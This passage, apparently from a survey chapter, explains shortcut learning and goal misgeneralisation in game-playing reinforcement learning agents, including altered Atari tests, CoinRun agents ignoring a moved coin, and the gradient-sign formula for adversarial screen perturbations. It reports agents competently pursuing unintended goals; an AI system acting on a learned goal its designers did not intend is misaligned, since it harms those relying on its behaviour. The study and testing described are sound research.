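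History is also useful, as shown by the drone that kept no memory of trees. It is hard to keep the information history gives about the world while removing the clue it gives about the previous action.

### Finding out which inputs matter

De Haan and colleagues propose a remedy that treats each part of the observation as a possible cause of the expert's action. If the observation has n separate parts, the policy could use any of 2ⁿ subsets of them. That is more than a billion subsets for the 30 numbers that describe a Pong screen in their experiment. They trained a single network for all these subsets by hiding a random selection of its inputs each time, so that it learned to act on whichever inputs remained.

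The program then searches for the best selection of inputs, either by running policies with different selections and comparing their total rewards, or by querying an expert about what to do in the situations where those policies disagree most. It avoids trying every selection by estimating how much each input adds to the result and keeping the useful ones.

In the games Pong and Up'n Down, the method used rewards from play to make policies trained on the numbered screens perform as well as those trained without the number. It also helped in Enduro. To check the method, the researchers replaced the inputs it had rejected in Pong with random values and redrew the screen. The ball and paddles stayed in place while the number changed or became unreadable, so the method had identified the intended causes in that game.

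Its limits are considerable:

- The inputs must separate causes from irrelevant details. A screen is a grid of pixels, so a second network first had to compress it into a short list of numbers, which lowered the scores even when there was no misleading cue. When the researchers deliberately mixed the inputs in a simple task, the method did worse.
- Comparing rewards means letting bad policies act, which is harmless in Pong but dangerous in traffic.
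- Asking an expert was safer but did not work in the Atari games. The researchers suspect that agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to the reward.
- They tested the method only with cues they had added themselves.

Chuang and colleagues judged that this method and other early ones performed poorly on images, and changed the network's training instead. One part of their network takes past frames as input and learns to predict the change in the expert's action since the previous step. In the braking example, this change is zero on 398 of 400 steps, and knowing the previous action barely helps predict the other two. A second part combines the first part's learned features with the current frame to choose the action. This network did better than earlier methods in the CARLA driving simulator, though its design does not guarantee that all information about the previous action is removed.

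A newer approach records where the expert looks. In *GABRIL* (Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues, 2025), an eye tracker followed people's gaze while they played Atari games for 1,160 minutes and drove in CARLA for 71 minutes. Training then encouraged the network to respond most strongly to the parts of the image where the person had looked. The gain over ordinary cloning was 179% larger than the next best method's in Atari and 76% larger in CARLA, and the policy needed no eye tracker once trained. Gaze data would discourage a network from relying on the dashboard, but it shows only where a driver looked, so it could not show whether the driver braked because a van was getting closer or because the van's brake lights were on.

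### Causes missing from the recordings

Misidentification can also arise when the learner has too little information. In Chuang and colleagues' CARLA tests, the expert was a program that knew the positions and speeds of other vehicles and pedestrians. If such an expert brakes for someone the camera can't see, the learner can only link the braking to something else in the image.

Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, point out that recordings with hidden influences are generally not enough to recover the expert's policy without a further assumption. They assume that any disturbance the expert did not observe, such as a gust of wind, adds to the action and becomes irrelevant after a known number of steps. Events from further back than that are then unrelated to the present disturbance, and their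 method uses these events to separate the expert's intended action from the noise.

According to Schulte and Poupart, reinforcement learning largely avoids hidden influences on the action if the agent learns from its own play. The agent's actions then depend only on what it observes and on its own random choices, so nothing hidden can affect both the action and the reward. When a deep Q-network presses "up" in Pong and saves a point, it learns about the effect of pressing "up", whereas a network trained to copy an expert learns only that the expert pressed it. The agent can still learn to rely on a shortcut, such as the colour of the ball.

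## Experiments on altered games

Researchers can check whether an agent relies on a shortcut by changing the game after training and testing the agent without further training. For example, if a Pong agent's score collapses when the ball changes colour, its policy depended on the old colour. If the score holds, the policy doesn't need that colour, but it may still depend on another feature that the researchers didn't change.

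### Delays that break a memorised game

An Atari emulator has no randomness of its own, so the same moves always produce the same game. An agent could therefore score well without using the screen. Machado, Bellemare and colleagues demonstrated this in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) with the Brute, a program that ignores the screen and searches for sequences of moves that earn many points. It did well in several games.

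One proposed remedy for memorised play is called sticky actions. On each frame, the emulator has a 0.25 probability of repeating the previous move instead of using the agent's choice. If the agent chooses a new move every four frames, the new move starts on time in 75% of cases and fails to run on any of the four frames only once in 256 times. This has little effect on a policy that responds to the screen, because it can correct a late move at its next decision. But a memorised game with 20 changes of move keeps its exact timing only about once in 315 attempts (0.75²⁰). The Brute's scores fell sharply under sticky actions. Many researchers now use them to train and test Atari agents.

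Good play with sticky actions shows that an agent is not blindly replaying a memorized sequence of moves. It rules out little else, because the rest of the game is the same as in training. The random moves in the deep Q-network's tests had the same limitation.

### New levels from the same generator

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced CoinRun, a platform game for measuring how well agents handle new levels. The player starts at the left of each level and has to get past pits and enemies to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a number, so the researchers could train agents on a fixed set of levels and test them on others. The generalisation gap is the score on the training levels minus the score on new ones.

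An agent trained on 100 levels can learn to jump when a certain piece of background appears, because that background always precedes the same pit. As levels are added, such associations become harder to memorize and a general rule about pits becomes more useful. Agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels did much worse on new levels than on the ones they had trained on, and some gap remained even with 16,000. A deeper network narrowed the gap, as did standard methods against overfitting, such as randomly switching off units during training (dropout) or altering the training images.

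Procgen, the 2020 successor to CoinRun, has 16 games with generated levels. In some of them, Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues found that agents needed as many as 10,000 training levels to score as well on new levels as on the training levels. Once the training set was large enough, adding levels often raised the training score too, so variety helped agents learn the game as well as generalize to new levels. The researchers also trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels. These agents got far enough along it to look competent by a conventional Atari score, but they did badly when the levels came in random order.

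The new levels come from the same generator as the training levels, so a small gap between scores on the two sets shows that an agent can handle new arrangements of familiar parts under the same rules. In CoinRun, every level had its coin at the far right. A later test that moved the coin showed that agents had learned to run to the end of the level.

### New modes and moved objects

Many Atari cartridges include several versions of a game, called modes, which players selected with switches on the console. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a motorway, other modes change the traffic. Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018), in *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, trained deep Q-networks on the default mode of four games and tested them on other modes. The agents played the other modes poorly, even though the modes look and play much alike. Dropout and a penalty on large weights improved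 the results. Networks trained with these methods were also better starting points for further training on a new mode, so ordinary training had fitted the networks too closely to the default mode.

Game modes often change several things at once. In *Schema Networks* (2017), Kansky, Silver and colleagues made smaller changes to Breakout, such as raising the paddle or adding a wall in the middle of the screen. An agent trained with A3C, an actor-critic method, did poorly on these versions. It probably struggled with the raised paddle partly because, as in the deep Q-network, the effect of a filter's response can depend on where the object is on the screen.

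The researchers' own system, the schema network, did much better. It learns local rules of cause and effect, for example that a ball moving right into empty space will be one position further right at the next step. These rules apply everywhere on the screen, so they still hold when the paddle moves. It chooses actions by searching for a chain of rules that leads to a reward.

The comparison was arguably uneven, because the schema network received a list of object parts and their positions, while A3C had to find them in the image. Kansky and colleagues also tested a version of A3C that received object information, and it did poorly too, so access to objects doesn't explain the whole difference. But the schema network also planned while it played, which A3C does not do, and its design assumed that the same rules hold at every location. The experiment shows that this combination transfers well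 in a simple version of Breakout, but not which part was responsible or how to obtain the list of objects from a more cluttered image.

### An opponent that stands still

Researchers cannot edit an Atari game's source code, because the publishers never released it. *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) instead alters games by overwriting the console's working memory while the game runs. In Freeway, memory cells 77 to 86 hold the colours of the cars, so setting them all to zero turns every car black. In other cases, the right cell is harder to find. Pong stores the opponent's paddle position in two cells, 21 and 50, but only changing cell 21 moves the paddle, because the game overwrites cell 50 at the next step.

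The "lazy enemy" version of Pong uses cell 21 to test for a particular shortcut. The computer opponent follows the ball up and down, so an agent could position its own paddle by watching the opponent's paddle instead of the ball. In the altered game, the program compares the ball's position in successive steps and, while the ball travels towards the agent, holds the opponent's paddle where it last touched the ball. The ball moves as before and stays in full view, and the opponent should be slightly easier to beat.

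The table gives average scores for agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and for people who had practised the original game.

| Game and change | PPO, original game | PPO, altered game | PPO trained on altered game | People, original | People, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −13.7 | −12.2 |
| Boxing, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | 0.6 | −12.8 |
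| Freeway, all cars at one speed | 31.4 | 20.4 | 29.1 | 21.7 | 22.4 |
| Freeway, all cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, another maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Frostbite, ice stays still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 640 | 726 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |
| Donkey Kong, no barrels | 3,480 | 0 | 0 | 7,320 | 50,000 |

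In seven of the nine cases, an agent trained on the altered game did about as well as the original agent had done on the original game, or better, so the same kind of network could learn the altered games. The Pong agent lost 28.6 points because of what it had learned, and its score fell to about that of the human players, who did badly on both versions. The human averages are rough, since some come from only three players.

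The two zeros have a different explanation. Without barrels or monkeys, a player can simply walk to the top of the level, but these PPO agents had never earned a reward for getting there. Training on the altered game didn't help, because the agents still never reached the goal. These results are better evidence about exploration and reward than about which visual cues the network uses.

An agent may score lower in the lazy-enemy test because it was following the opponent's paddle, or because a frozen opponent produces screens that never occurred in training and these disturb the network. The paddle-following shortcut is the better explanation, because agents also failed to catch the ball when the opponent was hidden, even though the ball behaved normally in both tests. Importance maps, which colour the parts of a screen that affect a decision, had not revealed this shortcut because they highlighted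 the ball as well as both paddles.

### People and agents on simpler games

A year later, Blüml and colleagues extended the test to 15 games and more kinds of agent, in the study that found Kangaroo agents punching monkeys instead of rescuing the joey. They wanted changes that make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same, because a lower score on a harder version may only reflect the added difficulty. Added difficulty cannot explain a lower score on a road without moving cars.

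Six of the agents learned from pixels: the deep Q-network (DQN), three related agents (M-DQN, C51 and i-DQN), PPO and IMPALA. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, while people improved on 13. Blüml and colleagues report that the pixel-based agents lost an average of between 50 and 140 points on simplified games, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a human scores 100. Agents that start with higher scores can lose more points, so these losses can't be used to rank the training methods by robustness.

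The Pong shortcut was not universal. IMPALA's average score fell only from 9 to 6 against the lazy enemy. A result for one training method should therefore not be generalized to all raw-video policies.

The human study also has weaknesses. The researchers kept the results of 128 of the 160 people who finished it. Everyone played the altered game last, so some of the improvement may come from extra practice. People also keep learning while they play, whereas the agents' weights stayed fixed. The preprint gives inconsistent counts of both the variations (30 and 32) and the participants (128 and 134). In October 2026, other papers from the group still cited it as a preprint.

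A more basic objection is that people start a game already knowing that cars hurt and ladders are for climbing, while a network starting from random weights has no such knowledge. This knowledge affects learning speed. *Human Learning in Atari* (Gershman and co-authors, 2017) reports that people learn to play several Atari games well in minutes, while the best agents of the time needed hundreds of hours of play. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues redrew the objects in a platform game so that players couldn't recognise them. People then took many times longer to finish it.

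People's prior knowledge is a weaker objection to the comparison when the agent already seemed to have the skill being tested. An agent that had learned to meet the ball with its paddle would need no knowledge of the outside world to keep doing so when the opponent froze. Prior knowledge better explains the difference in Kangaroo, where a person can guess that a mother should go to her joey even if nothing on the way earns points. The comparison therefore shows a real difference in how people's and agents' skills transfer, but it can't separate the effect of the learning method from that of a lifetime's experience.

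Newer experiments tested whether the failures came from the memory edits themselves. *JAXtari* (Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt more than 45 Atari games in code that researchers can edit directly. This allows changes that memory edits could not make, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo, whose positions the console does not keep in working memory. The team trained PPO agents on 15 of the rebuilt games and tested them on altered versions. Most scores fell, and a few rose. Because the rebuilt games don't use memory edits, the edits can't be the cause of these drops.

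The team also cautions that not every change makes a fair test. Turning a bonus into a penalty changes the goal, so an agent that plays as before is still doing what its training rewarded. The team recommends reporting changes in appearance, motion and reward separately. It does not expect an agent trained on the original games to transfer directly to the rebuilt ones, even if the copies are faithful, because small differences in timing can disrupt its play.

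### Giving the agent objects

If agents fail because they rely on the wrong pixels, showing them only the relevant objects might help. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) hid the background and trained ordinary convolutional networks with PPO on what was left. "Object masks" kept each object's appearance, "binary masks" showed every object as a white box, "class masks" gave each type of object its own shade, and "planes" put each type in a separate image. Another agent received a list of numbers, such as the objects' positions, instead of an image.

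All of them won the original Pong 21–0, but their scores on the altered versions varied widely:

| Input | Lazy enemy | Hidden enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pixels | −4.4 | not reported |
| Object masks | 20.0 | 21.0 |
| Binary masks | 11.3 | 21.0 |
| Class masks | 8.3 | 21.0 |
| Planes | 12.4 | 21.0 |
| List of numbers | −21.0 | −20.9 |

The masked agents played perfectly with no opponent in view, so they did not need to see the opponent to find the ball. Three of them still lost many points when the opponent was visible but frozen, which suggests that its position influenced them somewhat. The agent with the list did worst, although it received the ball's position directly. In a list, the opponent's height is just another number, and nothing steers training towards the ball's height. The researchers think convolution helped the masked agents because its filters respond to nearby things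 together, and the ball comes close to the agent's paddle while the opponent never does.

Masks helped more with changes in appearance than with changes in the rules. In Freeway, new traffic behaviour still lowered the masked agents' scores considerably. In River Raid, where the player flies a plane along a winding river, the masked agents coped worse with a change than the pixel agent did. All the agents scored about 8,000 in the original game. When the river was made straight, the pixel agent lost about 15% of its score and the masked agents lost between 63% and 67%. The masks had hidden the river, so those agents had probably learned to follow its usual course. A designer who chooses what to hide from an agent may remove information it needs and leave it to rely on a shortcut.

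Object positions can also mislead because they are measured from the corner of the screen. In Asterix, a cauldron five units to the right of the player calls for the same move on every platform, but its coordinates differ on each. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, instead gave agents each object's position relative to the player. If p is an object's position, q is the player's and the whole scene shifts by s, then

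(p + s) − (q + s) = p − q,

so the input stays exactly the same. They tested this on 13 Atari games with two types of network, a transformer and a simpler fully connected one, and compared both with a pixel-based PPO agent. The table shows how much of their score the agents lost when the researchers moved the picture within its empty border, and on a set of HackAtari changes. Each of these two tests covered 10 of the games.

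| Agent | Loss when the picture moves | Loss on HackAtari changes |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 88% | 7% |
| Screen coordinates, simple network | 44% | 62% |
| Screen coordinates, transformer | 50% | 30% |
| Relative coordinates, simple network | 5% | 7% |
| Relative coordinates, transformer | about 1% | 4% |

The pixel agent's 88% loss fits the explanation for A3C's trouble with a raised paddle. Its small loss on the HackAtari changes is harder to reconcile with the large drops in the study with human players. The selection of games and changes may differ, and so does the measure. Derstroff and colleagues calculate

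retained share = (altered score − lowest possible score) / (original score − lowest possible score),

which makes a Pong agent that falls from 21 to −4.4 retain 40%, although it has gone from winning every point to losing the match. They also average only the middle half of the results, so a collapse in a quarter of them may leave the figure unchanged. Object information did not make agents robust unless it came in a suitable form. With screen coordinates, both object-based agents lost less than the pixel agent when the picture moved, but far more on the HackAtari changes.

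These agents learn from object positions that a program reads without error from the game's memory, not from raw video. A person chooses the reference object from which the positions are measured. In a simple game of tag, the transformer caught its target 22.4 times per round when positions were relative to the player, 20.7 times when they were relative to the target, and only 0.7 times when they were relative to an irrelevant moving object. A good description of the scene can therefore help a great deal, but a network that starts from pixels has to find that description itself.

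Much of the evidence on simplified games and object-based agents comes from overlapping teams centred on the Technical University of Darmstadt. These teams share tools, which makes their experiments easier to compare, but the evidence would be stronger if other groups confirmed it.

### Changes designed to cause mistakes

The experiments so far used changes that a person might notice and describe. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, instead calculated which tiny change to the pixels would do the most harm. For a screen x, they computed

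x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ),

where J is a measure of error that grows as the network moves away from the action it prefers, ∇ₓJ shows how J responds to each pixel, and ε limits how much any pixel can change. Every pixel becomes slightly lighter or darker, whichever raises the error. Changes too small for a person to notice sharply lowered the scores of agents in four Atari games, including Pong and Space Invaders. The attack often worked even when the researchers calculated it on a different network that had learned the same game, though less well.

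Such small changes matter because their effects can add up across the whole input. Suppose the difference in value between two moves is a weighted sum of the 28,224 numbers in the input, and every weight is 0.01 or −0.01. Changing each number by 0.004, about one step on a 255-step brightness scale, in the most harmful direction shifts the sum by 28,224 × 0.01 × 0.004, or 1.13. If the direction of each change is random, most of the changes cancel out, and the typical shift is √28,224 × 0.01 × 0.004, or 0.007. The designed change therefore shifts the sum 168 times as far as random noise of the same size typically does. Real networks respond to very small changes roughly as a weighted sum would.

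An agent can play for years with a noisy screen and never meet the one pattern that defeats it. Tests with designed changes check whether any harmful change exists within a limit, while tests with ordinary changes measure how well the agent copes with conditions that someone expects to occur, so neither can replace the other. An agent that passes the designed test at a limit of 0.004 may still fail against the lazy enemy, because a paddle in a different place changes some pixels from dark to bright, which exceeds that limit.

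Training can make agents much more resistant to changes designed to mislead them. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Huan Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) penalized a deep Q-network during training whenever a small change to the screen could alter its preferred move. Under attacks that could change each pixel by one brightness step, an ordinary network lost at Pong by 21 points, while the network trained with the penalty won by 21.

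Training agents to resist perturbations designed to fool them doesn't necessarily protect them from ordinary changes to the picture, and may make them less robust to those changes. Korkmaz (2023), in *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness*, tested Atari agents on changes such as different brightness and contrast, blur, and slight rotation. Agents trained this way were often less robust to these changes than agents with ordinary training.

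### Training on many games

If a wider range of levels improves transfer to new levels, a wider range of games might improve transfer to new games. *Investigating Multi-task Pretraining and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ali Taïga, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) tested a limited version of this idea using the modes of Atari games. With the total amount of training data fixed, agents trained on more modes did better on new ones. The advantage was sometimes larger after further training on the new mode than before it, so part of the benefit was faster adaptation.

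Generalist agents can be tested on entirely new games. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2, which builds on Gemini, a large model already trained on text and images, looks at the screen, follows instructions in ordinary language, and plays with a virtual keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (2025) reports tests in two games absent from the agent's training, the Viking survival game ASKA and Minecraft. The agent outperformed the first SIMA in both and completed some non-trivial tasks that its predecessor struggled with. The paper suggests that the agent's initial ability in a new game is approaching that of a person playing the game for the first time.

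The agent does better than the first SIMA, but the first SIMA struggled and was easy to improve on. "Absent from training" also has a narrower meaning for this agent than for a network that starts from random weights, because Gemini's training text probably included some of the large amount people have written about Minecraft. This partly answers the objection about human prior knowledge, since the agent now has prior knowledge too. It also makes it harder to tell whether the agent has learned a general skill at controlling games or knows facts about Minecraft.

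*Lumine* (2025), from ByteDance, describes another agent built on a pretrained vision-language model. The agent was trained on the adventure game Genshin Impact and then, without further training, completed a five-hour opening chapter of Honkai: Star Rail. This was a demanding test, but the two games share a developer and many conventions, so the result is closer to transfer between similar games than to adapting to arbitrary new rules.

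NVIDIA trained NitroGen by imitation, using about 40,000 hours of video from more than 1,000 games in which the players' controller inputs appeared on screen. The network learned to predict those inputs from the picture. After further training on a game it had not been trained on before, its success rate was up to 52% higher than that of a network trained from scratch. This is a relative gain, for example from 40% to about 61%. It shows that training on other games helps a network learn a new one, but not that the network can play the new game without further training.

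*NitroGen* (2026) also reports that its agent reacts to a short stretch of recent video, can't plan far ahead and doesn't follow language instructions. The agent's training data are weighted towards action games played with a gamepad, which may limit transfer to strategy and simulation games. The range of training games matters here, as the range of training levels did in CoinRun.

The test set-up can also change how general an agent appears. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, describes an evaluation whose scores were sensitive to the harness, the software that connects a model to a game. The game paused while each model chose its next move, and each task allowed at most 100 actions. The ball in Pong or a van on a road keeps moving while the policy computes, so success in a paused game is weak evidence that the same model could control something in real time.

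## Experiments that show which goal an agent has learned

An agent may score low on an altered game because it has lost its skill or because it is using that skill for something its designers did not intend. To find out which, researchers train an agent on levels where two goals require the same moves, then test it on levels where the goals require different moves. If the agent gets stuck or dies, the failure is one of capability, but if it skilfully reaches the wrong place, researchers call the failure goal misgeneralisation.

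Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first demonstrations of goal misgeneralisation in deep reinforcement learning, using PPO agents trained on altered Procgen games. In one of these games, CoinRun, moving the coin causes goal misgeneralisation. The paper gives a change in the screen's contrast as an example of a change that causes a capability failure instead.

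### The moved coin

In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall, and was the only source of reward, so "get the coin" and "run to the right" produced the same return. In the test levels, the coin was at a random reachable spot. The agent still dodged obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end.

Counting coins is a poor way to measure this failure, because an agent running right often hits the coin by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, found that a standard agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A baseline agent that chose randomly among moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50%. They think the trained agent's small advantage may have come from avoiding monsters, lava and dead ends. In one level, the trained agent repeatedly jumped against the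 right-hand wall while the coin lay in view behind it.

Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable to test whether the agent was heading for the wall or simply moving right. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time. But the critic's estimates of future return were highest just before the wall, and a coin on the screen made no discernible difference to them. The actor and critic had therefore learned different things, and anyone who inferred the agent's goal from its critic would have wrongly expected the agent to stop at the wall.

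### The cheese and the keys

In a maze game, the agent controlled a mouse that earned a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner during training. When Langosco and colleagues moved the cheese, the agent still went to the corner. The route to the corner differs from maze to maze, so the agent can't just have been repeating a memorised list of moves.

In another game, the agent earned a reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so it made sense to collect every key. The test levels had twice as many keys as chests, and the agent made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys in its own inventory, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

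The reward in this game was correct, unlike the one in CoastRunners, where the boat earned more points by circling. This agent gained nothing from the spare keys and lost some discounted return by opening chests later. Langosco and colleagues suggest that collecting keys was easier to learn because the agent found keys more often than it opened chests.

### Colour, shape and chance

In another maze experiment, the goal during training was a randomly placed yellow diagonal line. The test mazes contained a yellow gem and a red line. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. Whether this was a mistake depends on what the designer wanted, because nothing in training indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

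In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found a flaw in the test. The program shrank each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to 64 by 64, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. They built a simpler maze in which both objects stayed visible, and trained more than 1,000 agents. Most still preferred the yellow gem to a red line, but many preferred the line when it was green.

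Their explanation is that the network receives three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue light, and yellow is bright in both the red and green grids. An agent that has learned to find the yellow line in the green grid can also find a yellow gem there, but not a red line. An agent that uses the red grid can find the gem but not a green line. Which grid an agent used depended on the random seed, which set the network's starting weights and the training levels. In one check, agents' choices between a red line and a green line accounted for 56% of the variation in their choices between the gem and the red line. Something else also affected the agents' choices, but much of the apparent preference for colour over shape came from which grid the agent happened to use, so a second agent trained the same way with a different seed might choose differently.

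In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Their agents received larger pictures (128 by 128 pixels) of objects such as crosses and rings, which may partly explain the difference.

They trained 108 agents to reach one object, or one object and then another, and tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects. They gave every object a score for each agent, so that the chance of choosing object A over object B was

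1 / (1 + e^(score of B − score of A)).

Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. These agents had seen only one object at a time in training, so the reward did not require their choices to be consistent.

### Comparing two explanations of behaviour

To define goal misgeneralisation formally, Langosco and colleagues use a distinction from Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*. A device follows a fixed rule that turns inputs into outputs, while an agent acts to achieve some goal. For a recorded path τ, the definition compares two probabilities:

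p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) η(R), summed over possible goals R

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) η(d), summed over possible devices d

The first is the probability of the path if the system is pursuing a goal, averaged over all the goals it might have. The second is the probability of the path if the system is following a fixed rule, averaged over the possible rules. The weights η in these averages are how plausible each goal or rule is before anyone sees the path. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns a low reward in the new setting and its paths there are, on average, more probable if it is pursuing a goal than if it is following a fixed rule.

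A simplified case shows why skilful behaviour favours the first explanation. A path passes through ten situations, with four possible moves in each. If a device is equally likely to make any of the four moves in each situation, its chance of producing this path is one in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million. If it instead pursues one of 400 equally likely goals, and only one of them leads to this path, the chance is one in 400, which is about 2,600 times higher.

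The team checked the definition on paths through a small grid, which they generated with hand-written rules. The table gives −log p for each explanation, so a lower number means a better fit:

| Path | Agent | Device | Probability that it came from an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal in its training position | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goes to the old position after the goal moves | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
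| Wanders at random away from a memorised route | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Finds the goal wherever it is | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

The method classified all four correctly, but the result depends on which goals and devices people include. These devices could respond only to the type of square in front of them, so they could not easily imitate a journey to a fixed corner. Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in large environments. They did not apply it to the CoinRun agent, so the claim that it misgeneralised its goal rests on its observed behaviour.

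*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a looser definition that covers any learning system. Under this definition, a goal is consistent with a system's behaviour if the system performs well at it. The system must also be capable of the intended task in the new setting, for example after a little further training; otherwise the failure is one of capability. Neither definition requires the network to contain a representation of its goal.

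### Is a learned goal more than a shortcut?

A sceptic could say that calling what the agent learned a "goal" adds nothing to calling it a "shortcut" here. The network of Langosco and colleagues was literally a device, because it had no memory and received one frame at a time, so the same image always produced the same probabilities for each move. The rule "move right and avoid obstacles" describes the CoinRun agent's behaviour well without mentioning a goal, and it also predicts that the agent will go through the wall.

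*Bad Habits* (2023) explains similar failures without referring to goals. A policy affects what the agent sees, so it can create correlations that hold only along the agent's usual paths. For example, an agent that always leaves a building by the same corridor might learn to turn at a red door. If that corridor is blocked and the agent has to pass a different red door, it might turn the wrong way. *Breaking Habits* (2025) distinguishes this from causal confusion in imitation learning, where the learner does not help create the misleading correlation.

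Lack of memory does not seem to cause the CoinRun failure. Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a recurrent network, and their agent also ran past the coin. An agent also does not need memory to find a route through a maze that is fully visible on the screen.

The main argument for keeping the distinction is that an agent that stays competent can do more harm than one that breaks down. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order and learned to do so by following an expert bot. When they paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, it kept following and collected large penalties, even though it could observe its past rewards. It did far worse than an agent moving at random. When they turned its view upside down, it got stuck, which would usually lead to only small penalties.

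In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) compare goal misgeneralization to shortcut learning, except that the shortcut is a reward function instead of a policy. On that view, attributing a goal to an agent is useful when the goal predicts its behaviour in new settings better than a simple reaction does. The maze agent is a better example than the CoinRun agent, because "go to the upper right corner" predicts a different route in each new maze. Goals also conveniently summarise the orderly choices that Brown and Young found, but a network that headed for whichever object its filters responded to most strongly would make orderly choices too.

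### Varying where the goal appears

The simplest remedy is to include training levels where the intended and unintended goals require different moves. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues greatly reduced the failure by placing the coin at a random location in just 2% of training levels. Shah and colleagues varied the coin's position within the last 20% of every level, and their agent then found coins placed anywhere in the test levels.

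The maze agent needed more variety in where the cheese was placed. Langosco and colleagues placed it at random within a region in the upper right corner and gradually enlarged the region. The agent kept relying on location until the region was quite large. A designer would also have to know in advance to vary the cheese's location.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues explain why a few varied levels may not be enough. Suppose the best possible return in each level is 1, and the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of levels. An agent that always goes to the corner and earns nothing in those levels has an average return only 0.01 below the best possible. If training stops once the average is within 0.02 of the best, the agent may be left with this policy.

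They propose choosing training levels by regret instead:

regret = best possible return in the level − the agent's return.

One program selects the levels where the agent's regret is highest, and the agent trains on them. The aim, called minimax regret, is to make the largest regret as small as possible. An agent that ignores the cheese has a regret of 1 in the levels where it fails, so the program keeps selecting those levels. The researchers proved that a policy within 0.02 of the best possible worst-case regret would also be within 0.02 of the best return on any mix of the available levels.

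Researchers tested two practical versions of regret-based selection on three small maze games. One stores and replays high-regret levels, where the agent's return falls far short of the best possible, and the other also makes random edits to them. With ordinary random sampling, the agent that had to find cheese usually placed in a corner misgeneralised until about 10% of the training levels had the cheese elsewhere. With regret-based selection, 1% was enough to prevent this. The most effective combination used edits and exact calculations of the best possible return, and it worked in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the intended goal from the unintended one.

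Those exact calculations used an algorithm that solved each maze, which is rarely possible outside simple games. When the program instead used the highest return the agent had achieved in a level, the version with edits did worse than random sampling in the game of keys and chests. The agent rarely earned a high return in the levels with many keys, so the program underestimated how much better the agent could have done and selected those levels too seldom. The method also needs a correct reward in rare levels and a way to produce those levels. The agents received grids of yes-or-no values instead of images, so the results are weak evidence of whether the method would work with raw video.

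### Asking a person and predicting the outcome

Armstrong and colleagues tried a remedy that uses images but no rewards from the new levels. Their program, ACE, collected the first 50 steps of play in each of 50 test levels and compared them with situations that had or had not earned a reward in training. It produced two possible reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person then looked at an example image for each and picked the correct one. After further training on the new levels with that reward function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. An agent trained on the average of the two functions, without the person's choice, got it in 65.42%.

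The retrained agent clearly improved on 59.13%, and it sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed. But it still missed the coin in more than a quarter of levels, and unlike the standard agent, it had practised in the new setting. The result is hard for others to check because ACE is proprietary.

People can read the rules of a decision tree, unlike the weights of a convolutional network, so they can see that an agent has learned the wrong thing before it fails. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a decision-tree policy trained on a grid where the goal and a patch of lava never moved. The tree's rules solved that level but showed that the agent had not learned the general task.

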